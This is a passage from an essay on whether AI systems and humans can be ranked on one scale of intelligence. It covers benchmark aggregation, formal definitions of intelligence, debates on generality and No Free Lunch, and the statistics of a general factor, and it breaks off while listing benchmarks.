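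Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores with formulas that penalize low scores to different degrees. GPT-5 gets 58% from the ordinary average (a point higher than the original figure), 16% from the geometric mean and 0% from the harsher harmonic mean. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over the whole range of formulas, gives 24%. The 16% depends on Fourati's decision to replace the zero with a tiny constant, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero.

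Model Y evidently exists, since the same profile can score anywhere from 58% to 0%, depending on the formula. But no formula puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because in the original results GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities and better on seven.

The comparison with people is less informative because the score for each ability is capped. Full marks represent a well-educated adult, so a machine that beat every human at everything would get 100%, the same as the adult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are far smarter than people on some specific tasks, but the capped scores don't show this.

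### Why counting wins does not solve the problem

We cannot always avoid weights by counting abilities and ranking first whichever mind leads on more of them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail, using a benchmark that records how accurately, quickly and briefly language models answer questions. On formal logic, three models came out as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third |
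|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two of three, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two of three, so the ranking is circular. Gordienko and colleagues found circular rankings like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's positions on the three measures gets rid of the circles, but adding another model can then change the order of two models already in the comparison. The researchers found examples of this in 44 subjects. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this sort if it has to work for all possible rankings.

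This is probably the most rigorous version of the case against ranking, but it has limits. Speed and brevity are measures of efficiency, so the circles do not show that reasoning, memory and social skill would produce them too. Circles also disappear when the measures fit together in certain ways, for example if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that the researchers examined. A model that leads on every measure cannot be part of a circle either, because it wins every count.

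### How often one mind dominates another

Dominance avoids all these difficulties, but it may be rare. Suppose we draw two minds at random from a population in which k abilities vary independently, with no ties. The chance that the first mind leads on every ability is (1/2)^k. The second mind has the same chance, so the probability that one dominates the other is twice that, or 2^(1 − k). This is 1 in 8 for four abilities and 1 in 512 for ten.

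Correlation between abilities raises these chances a great deal. If the scores follow bell curves and every two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one mind dominates the other across k abilities is 2/(k + 1), which is 2 in 5 for four abilities and 2 in 11 for ten. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, one mind would always dominate the other.

The same arithmetic helps to interpret Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting what percentage of the people each system beats on each faculty. Evaluators would not need to weigh one faculty against another, but they would still have to combine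 the tasks within each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may beat very few individuals on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would trail it on every one. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty is much more impressive, because it leads at least 90% of the sample on all ten. At most 1% of people can beat it on each faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one of the ten, however the faculties are correlated.

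### Will any machine lead on everything?

Griffiths predicted that AI will be better than people in some ways and worse in others because there are many ways of being smart. The figure of 1 in 512 supports this forecast well if machines resemble random members of the human population, because a mixed result is then by far the most likely.

But developers keep improving their machines. A machine with a 95% chance of beating a randomly chosen person on each of ten independent abilities would lead on all ten about 60% of the time. If the chance on each ability rises to 99%, it would lead on all ten about 90% of the time. The number of abilities has not changed, so anyone making the forecast needs a reason to think that machines will stay below people on at least one of them.

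Kelly at least offers such a reason. He says that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist would. After 200 years of industry, some machines run faster, lift more or cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs may explain why the best system for any one job will be a specialist. They do not show that people will remain better than machines at anything, because a machine can be worse than every specialist at the specialist's own job and still be better than we are. Trade-offs are also less severe when resources can grow. Skulls limit the size of brains, but a company can add more computers.

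A developer could also combine many specialist programs and send each task to the right one. Kelly might deny that the result is a single entity. Burnell and colleagues would test it as one system, with all its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how their systems work. They admit that this has an odd consequence, much like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But for someone who wants to know what a system can do, it matters little whether the ability comes from one program or many.

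Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a different reason. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. But a machine that works differently from people need not do worse, as with the lookup table for the Rubik's cube.

The forecast also depends on how finely we divide up abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that people cannot talk to dolphins by echolocation or dodge softballs while hovering in place. If such feats count, people do not dominate dolphins or hummingbirds. If we list enough narrow tasks, hardly any mind will dominate any other, and the claim that no system will exceed humans at everything becomes true but uninteresting. The claim is a substantial prediction that could be false if we use Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties instead.

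### What the gap between people and chimpanzees shows

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite Davis's review. They grant that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they point to a "clear and qualitative gap" between people and chimpanzees, and argue that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

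This example does not depend on people being better than chimpanzees at everything. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) reports that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and apparently beat them at some video games, including ones with complicated mazes. The gap Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind must therefore depend on how many abilities people lead on, how large the leads are and how much those abilities matter.

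Research on animals broadly supports this picture. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) reviewed the evidence on memory, tools, problem solving, social understanding and communication. They found no uniquely human trait that explains our superior performance by itself. Scrub jays hide extra food in a room where they have learned not to expect breakfast. A crow has bent a wire into a hook to solve a problem that children rarely solve before age eight or nine. But when a reward could fall from either of two exits, children of three or four hold a hand under each, and apes do not. Laland and Seed conclude that humans are "flexible cognitive all-rounders" whose abilities strengthen one another. For example, language lets people share plans and hear what others think of those plans. If so, Kelly's trade-offs are not the only way abilities affect one another.

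The chimpanzee case is strong evidence against the claim that minds cannot be ranked at all, because only a very strange weighting of abilities would put chimpanzees above humans. The case also shows why it may not be reassuring if machines never surpass us in every ability. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, but this has not given them any say in what people do with their forests.

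Vinding still thinks the comparison is misleading. Much of the gap between modern people and chimpanzees comes from symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have neither, so Vinding calls this a "zero-to-one" difference and argues that nobody can repeat it. A future machine might have better physics than ours, but it could not go from no physics to some, because we already have some. Most of the leap also happened long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science and mathematics as we do, but no culture that could teach these subjects. On this view, much of the credit belongs to networks of people and their books and tools, and less to the individual brain.

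The anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly says in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that the human capacity for culture did not "just pop up as a byproduct of intelligence" but is a specialised product of natural selection. He also thinks that larger and better-connected populations accumulate know-how faster.

Vinding is right that the chimpanzee example mixes a comparison between individual minds with a comparison between a civilisation and a species that has none. The second gap is much larger, and anyone who attributes it to a somewhat better brain will expect too much from a somewhat better machine. But individual minds still matter. As Vinding himself says, any educated person can learn a good deal about the history of life, and no chimpanzee can. Culture may explain why we can do so much more than early humans could, but chimpanzees cannot take part in it because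 their minds differ from ours.

A further leap may still be possible. Vinding argues that people already understand physics, economics and the general principles of minds, so no future intelligence will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. That may be true, but we could understand a rival in general terms and still be unable to keep up with it, just as many people understand how a chess program works and still lose to it.

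Culture may not favour people over machines for long, either. Griffiths argues that people depend on culture partly because they cannot copy what they know from one brain to another. Machines that can copy their knowledge would not need to teach each new machine from the beginning, and they could start from what people have already written down.

Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. Someone who cites only the chimpanzees is relying on the one comparison in which the cleverer animal took over the world.

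MIRI replies that machines could have advantages much larger than any difference between mammals. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, but a group of AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Speed also bears on Vinding's objection, because even if human power comes from thousands of years of accumulated work, fast machines might accumulate their own in much less time. How much less depends on what the work requires. MIRI's writer admits that if a discovery needs a huge particle accelerator, building it could delay the machines more than their thinking speed would.

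## Asking whether ability in one domain carries over to others

AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people would probably make many discoveries, but they wouldn't necessarily be good at diplomacy. Anyone who argues from "smarter at science" to "smarter" in general has to show whether the ability would carry over. That depends partly on what "smarter" means, and people in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

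### Smarter as having more skills

In the simplest sense, a smarter system does more things well. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) turn this into a measurement by choosing a range of tasks, deciding how likely each is to come up, and averaging the system's performance. They call this average "generality" and prefer that term to "intelligence" because it does not assume that a hidden trait lies behind the performance.

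An average score across several domains does not show whether ability in one carries over to the others. An office that employs a lawyer, a plumber and a chess champion has more skills than any one of them, but the plumber's skill does not improve the chess champion's play. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds a robot to play handball, badminton and polo, aiming only for good average performance. In their story, the robot ends up with abilities that transfer flexibly among the three games. This transfer is an assumption, because three separate programs in one robot could reach the same average.

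### Smarter as learning more efficiently

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to using skill as the measure of intelligence. Developers can produce skill at a known task by building in the solution or supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. After it was opened to the public, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

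Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition has four other terms.

- The scope is the set of tasks that count. Chollet considers the choice subjective and recommends tasks that matter to people.
- Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it practises, including anything its developers built in.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice.
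- Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution on the test differs from the simplest solution that worked in practice. If the same solution works for both, the difficulty is zero.

Roughly, each task contributes skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience), and the system's intelligence is a weighted average of these contributions. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.3 units of experience, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. If the second needs 0.7 units, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. The lookup table for the Rubik's cube scores 0, however well it performs, because it already holds every answer and never has to generalize.

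*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that learning efficiently is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. The doubt seems reasonable. A patient would rather have a surgeon with 20 years of practice than a brilliant student who could catch up in five. Likewise, anyone worried about what a machine might do should care about the skills it has, however efficiently it learned them.

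Chollet's formula does not measure transfer directly either. For simplicity, the system starts each new task with only the memory it had at the outset, although Chollet notes that the formula could be extended to systems that keep learning. A system could therefore learn chess quickly and then French quickly without chess having helped with French.

### Smarter as succeeding in more environments

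The third meaning comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They drew on many psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game that pays the player for guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Their formula is:

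Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
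- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and a fairly complicated one. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher because it can learn easy patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, and wondered whether some learning programs might come close to human scores.

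The formula makes the single-scale view exact by giving every possible agent one number, but that number depends heavily on the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe (about 12 characters of ordinary text), yet those that take 100 or fewer determine nearly all of the score.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an IQ test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects this justification for the weights. People usually want the simplest continuation of a number series,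 but it does not obviously follow that success in very simple environments is most of what intelligence is.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters when describing something long, but each extra bit halves a weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, though they expected little effect for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

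Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. That machine uses a language in which a very short program describes a world that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from the chosen agent's behaviour.

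Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test based on the formula and got much the same results after minor changes to the machine. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how different a reasonable machine could be. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests treating this dependence on the choice of machine as an advantage, since a machine with short programs for chess-like environments would yield a measure of chess intelligence. But then somebody has to decide which abilities matter before using the formula to rank anyone.

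Comparing agents without weighting the environments does not help, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. At the first point where two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. So if "smarter than humans" meant better in every computable environment, nothing could be smarter than humans, and humans could not be smarter than chimpanzees or an agent that does nothing.

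### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, a report in The Decoder, gives both sides. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialized and that its generality is "simply an illusion". He said people play chess badly, for example, because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

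Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but wrote that in theory a general system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

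Hassabis's point about hunter-gatherers is much stronger than his point about learning anything computable with unlimited time. Unlimited time makes the bar low because, as Legg and Hutter had observed, a system may need little intelligence to solve a problem in the very long run, since it can simply try a vast number of solutions. The point about hunter-gatherers concerns what people have managed in limited time. Chollet makes a similar point about human bodies, which evolution shaped for running on the savanna but which people also use to climb Everest and swim across lakes.

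LeCun and three co-authors make a fuller case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They argue that people who call humans general are reasoning in a circle, because they define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that if Carlsen is the best that human adaptation can do, humans cannot adapt well to every task.

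They answer Hassabis by denying that humans are general in either sense. Even if brains could in principle compute anything, limits on time, memory and attention restrict them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our ..."

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who defines general intelligence as the human range and then cites humans as proof that it exists. It doesn't apply to someone who uses the human range as a standard for machines, because a machine can still fall short of that standard or exceed it. In ordinary use, "general" rarely means "universal". A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not all kinds. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field.

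The chess example shows that people play at a low level by a machine's standards, but not that they can learn only a narrow range of skills. Carlsen learned chess with the same kind of brain that other people use for law or plumbing, whereas most chess programs can learn neither.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, a view close to Chollet's. LeCun has since taken the same position in a post that The Decoder reported, where he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

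A system of this kind would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence if it had adapted to enough tasks. LeCun thinks general intelligence is an illusion, but he and his co-authors still propose that the field aim to build machines that surpass people.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, the first of which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. When the answers are yes or no, they average 50% accuracy on cases they have not seen, the same as tossing a coin.

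To see why, suppose we know whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and have to guess whether it rained on Wednesday. There are eight possible patterns of rain over the three days. One forecaster, the repeater, always guesses that Wednesday was like Tuesday, and another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Repeater | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
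| Dry | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |

Each forecaster is right in four of the eight patterns, and no other rule can do better. Whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, two patterns fit, one with a dry Wednesday and one with a wet Wednesday, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

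But real weather tends to persist. Suppose the two patterns with no change each have a probability of 35%, and the other six have 5% each. The repeater is now right 35 + 35 + 5 + 5 = 80% of the time, and the contrarian 20%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to these forecasters because it covers the case where all eight patterns are equally likely.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is better than others across all possible problems, but it allows one that is better across nearly all the problems anyone will ever face, if those problems share regularities and the learner is good at finding them. The contrarian would do well in a world where the weather usually changed from day to day, but in ours it usually stays the same.

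Wolpert makes a related point about how scientists choose methods. They normally test several methods on data the methods have not seen and keep the one that does best. Hardly any scientist would keep the one that does worst, but this would work just as well if all possible problems were equally likely. Wolpert uses that assumption to compare algorithms and says that the theorems are not an argument for believing it.

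He also warns against dismissing the theorems too quickly. Pointing out that real-world problems are not all equally likely does not show that one algorithm is better, because the actual pattern of problems might favour a different one. Someone who claims that a machine will be good at everything that matters needs to say what those tasks have in common.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which the search version of the theorem holds for a limited set of equally likely problems. All search methods do equally well if, and only if, shuffling the values in any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. Suppose we want to find a wet day among Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday by looking up as few days as possible. If exactly one day was wet, and each was equally likely, every order of looking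 takes two tries on average. But if the weather could change at most once, from dry to wet, we should look at Wednesday first, because if any day was wet, Wednesday was. They report that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have the shuffling property.

There is also evidence that problems from very different fields share some structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) examined how far a computer can compress real datasets. Answers that follow a pattern compress into a short description of it, while random answers hardly compress at all. Nearly all possible datasets are random, but the real ones they tested compressed well.

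Goldblum and colleagues then took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as if they were pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. These tables have none of the spatial structure of a photograph. The networks still learned from them, and the researchers could prove that much of what the networks learned would hold for new cases. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models. The researchers conclude that the world mostly produces simple patterns and that neural networks have a built-in bias toward them.

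This is strong evidence that one design can learn many things, but it isn't evidence of transfer. The vision networks learned about airline delays from airline delay data, with no help from any earlier training on photographs.

### Whether generalists must lose to specialists

Kelly's second claim, in his essay on The Technium, is that "humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs", because engineering involves a trade-off between breadth and quality. Goldfeder and colleagues apply a version of this argument to machine learning. They argue that a system with finite energy can concentrate it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and if it tries to cover infinitely many tasks, each gets almost none.

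The argument about energy works if learning one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose a developer can use 100 units of training on either a specialist, which trains on one task, or a generalist, which divides them equally among ten. If no learning carries over, the generalist gets 10 units' worth of training on each task. But if training on each task is half as useful for every other task, it gets 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 units' worth on each. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while the generalist could match them with about 182.

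Learning one task can also make a model worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but can do harm when they compete for the model's capacity or require conflicting changes to it. They cite a 2017 overview of the field for this and report no experiment of their own. Their best example of specialization is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a machine that could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match AlphaFold at proteins, unless it contained something like separate specialists.

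That exception considerably weakens the case against general systems, since some large language models already send each query to specialized parts of the model. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing among many learning methods by testing each on data it has not seen adds little overhead, and the benefit soon outweighs it. A general system can therefore work partly by choosing well among specialists.

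Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, had raised the question before Kelly. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible but asked whether it might be much harder to build than people assume. He imagined minds with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and multiplied the three scores to get a mind's power. Suppose the following minds take equal effort to build.

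| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours balanced minds. But a small change in the scores could reverse this. If the same effort could produce a generalist with a score of 14 for each ability, its power would be 2,744, which is more than the specialist's.

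Much also depends on whether specialists can work together. Armstrong supposed that joining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) to a spatial one (5, 100, 5) might give only (21, 21, 5), a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. If they could combine without loss, they would have (100, 100, 5) and a power of 50,000. Armstrong used these numbers to illustrate how general intelligence might fail, and did not base them on measurements. In this illustration, Kelly would need to establish that broad minds require far more resources than narrow ones and that narrow ones combine badly.

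Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that people became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution could have produced an animal specialized for either job. This would be hard to explain if building a general mind and letting it specialize were a poor way to get a good chemical engineer. Armstrong replied that human success may show only that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", and that society took a long time to build up its present power. Even so, the example is evidence against a strict rule that generalists lose to specialists. A specialist with a head start may beat a generalist at a fixed task, but new tasks keep appearing, and at first they have no specialists.

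### What experiments on people show

None of this shows that learning one skill makes people better at unrelated ones. Learning Spanish helps with Italian because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar. When training improves performance on a task that has little in common with the trained one, psychologists call it far transfer. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found little far transfer from training in chess, music or memory. Chess lessons, for example, probably won't do much for children's arithmetic.

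Human ability can fail to carry over even between tasks that look almost identical. Chollet describes experiments in which people quickly found nearly the shortest round trip through a small set of points. But when they had to find the longest route instead, they did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Chollet suspects that people solve the first puzzle with abilities that evolved for navigation, which are no use for the second. He adds that people do well at puzzles in two dimensions, do much worse in three, and can hardly manage four.

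These results support LeCun's view that human minds are more specialized than they seem. They are weaker evidence that people cannot learn widely, because someone whose arithmetic doesn't improve from playing chess can still learn arithmetic. People may be able to do many things mostly because they can learn each one separately, and only a little because learning one helps with the next. If machines are similar, a machine trained to do mathematics would not become good at diplomacy as a result, but the same training method might also work for diplomacy. That would require suitable practice and a way to tell good diplomacy from bad, which is much harder to provide than the answer to a sum.

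### Why correlated abilities may not transfer

Training one mental ability does not necessarily improve the others, even though people's scores on different mental tests tend to go together. Chollet illustrates this with physical fitness. If we tested many people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, we would expect those who did well on one to do fairly well on the others, because good lungs and good general health help with all four. But a year of practising basketball throws will not make someone much faster at running a marathon.

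Whether training carries over depends on what it changes. Long runs improve the lungs, so they also help with swimming, whereas throwing practice mostly improves throwing. Chess lessons seem more like throwing practice, in that they teach people about chess without changing whatever good performers on many different tests have in common.

Chollet describes the same kind of mistake in the history of AI. Early researchers knew that people use planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess, and assumed that a machine would need these general abilities to play well. But a machine can become skilled at chess without them, and there is no clear way to get from that skill to the general abilities. Deep Blue's builders learned little from it beyond how to make a chess program.

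Comparisons among finished AI models have the same weakness as comparisons among people. If one company's model beats another's at both mathematics and law, training in mathematics may have helped with law, or the company may have used more computing power and more text of every kind. A better test would take two copies of the same model, give one extra training in mathematics and the other an equal amount of training in something else, and then test both on law. If the first copy did better, the training in mathematics would have carried over to law. If both did equally well, even a perfect correlation between the two abilities across models would be no reason to expect progress in mathematics to bring progress in law.

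Skill at building AI systems could carry over to other domains even without transfer of this kind. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined an intelligence that specializes in creating other specialized intelligences. Such a machine might know nothing about law or diplomacy and still produce a system that was good at either. Armstrong had considered a similar case, a program that is very good at writing other programs for particular jobs. He doubted that such a narrow skill could exist, because someone who writes a program for a job usually has to understand the job.

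## Reading the evidence for a general factor in people and AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models show the same pattern even more strongly. If one number accounts for most of the differences in test scores, it doesn't necessarily follow that intelligence is a single property, as height is. Whether it follows depends on how researchers arrive at the number, which is easiest to see with measurements of bodies.

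### Size in turtles

In 1960 Jolicoeur and Mosimann published a study of size and shape in painted turtles. Their data, described in adeverse's *Morphological Study of the Painted Turtle*, give the length, maximum width and height of 48 animals. A longer turtle is usually wider and higher too. If we plot each turtle as a point in three dimensions, the points form a cloud shaped roughly like a cigar, and the turtles differ mostly in where they lie along its length.

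The long axis of the cigar is the first principal component. Klingenberg's *Multivariate Allometry*, a review of research on body proportions, describes it as the straight line that passes closest to all the points. Its share of the variance is the proportion of the total spread along this line. In studies of growing animals, the share is sometimes more than 99%.

Parts can grow at different rates even when the share is high. In Klingenberg's example of vole skulls, the weights on the first component are about 2/3 for length, 2/3 for width and 1/3 for height. The measurements are logarithms, so a skull that is 10% longer is typically about 10% wider but only 5% higher.

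Some biologists define size as a component of this kind. *Multivariate Discrimination by Shape in Relation to Size* defines it as the factor that best predicts all the distances measured on the animals in a population, rather than as "a single variable such as biomass or a standard length."

Height is a single measurement, whereas size in this technical sense is a summary of many. If test scores have a general factor, intelligence is like size in this sense. Critics who say there are many ways to be smart could still be right, just as two turtles of the same size can have different shapes.

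A strong first component does not show what caused it, even in body measurements. Klingenberg wrote that biologists knew relatively little about the developmental processes that make body parts vary together, and that anyone who infers such processes from the pattern of variation should confirm them by direct observation.

### From correlations to a share of variance

A correlation of 1 between two tests means their scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 means the scores have no straight-line relation. A researcher finds the first component of K tests as follows.

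1. Rescale the scores on each test so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The K tests then have a total variance of K.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two tests. Four tests form six pairs.
3. Give each test a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and use the weights to compute a total for each person. The first component is the set of weights that makes these totals vary as much as possible.
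4. Divide the variance of the totals by K to get the component's share.

If every pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal and the share is (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K. For four tests, a correlation of 0.90 gives a share of (1 + 3 × 0.90) ÷ 4 = 92.5%, and a correlation of 0.73 gives 80%. If the correlations differ between pairs, the share is at least what the formula gives for their average.

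The share never falls to zero. Four unrelated tests still give 25%, and ten give 10%. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 62.5% with four tests and 55% with ten. So a high share from a few tests is less impressive than the same share from dozens.

### The general factor in people

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises more than a century of research on people. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated, and proposed "general intelligence" as the explanation. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and cultures. The first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores and predicts education, performance at work and health. Most researchers place broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, below the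 general factor, and narrower abilities below those.

Krakauer distinguishes the component, which hardly anybody disputes, from a mental capacity that produces it. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed the speed or efficiency of the brain. Suppose such a capacity accounts for half of the variance in each of ten tests, and the other half is specific to that test. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.5, and the first component accounts for 55% of the total variance, well within the human range.

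Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear in test scores without a single underlying capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small abilities that vary independently, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests share about 250 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the general factor accounts for about 55% of the variance in scores, even though the underlying abilities are all independent.

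A more recent explanation, mutualism, is that abilities strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose ten abilities start out independent, and each extra point in one adds 0.075 of a point to each of the others. Once these effects have fully accumulated, each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, and the share is again 55%.

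The three explanations therefore predict the same table of correlations, and adding more tests of the same kind would not show which is right. If all tests correlate at 0.5, total scores on two separate sets of 20 tests correlate at 0.95, whether the cause is mental energy, overlapping abilities or mutual reinforcement. So Krakauer's report that general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95 is not strong evidence of a single capacity.

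Researchers need experiments that change an ability to choose between the explanations. If mutualism is right, improving one ability should eventually raise others. The experiments that found little far transfer are evidence against a strong effect of this kind in adults, though it might still occur in children. The general factor in people is therefore evidence that abilities go together, but it cannot establish why.

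### Treating AI models as test-takers

Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the same method to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores are missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all of the following:

- MMLU, which tests general knowledge
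- GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems
- MATH, a set of competition problems
- HumanEval, which tests programming
- GPQA Diamond, which tests advanced science

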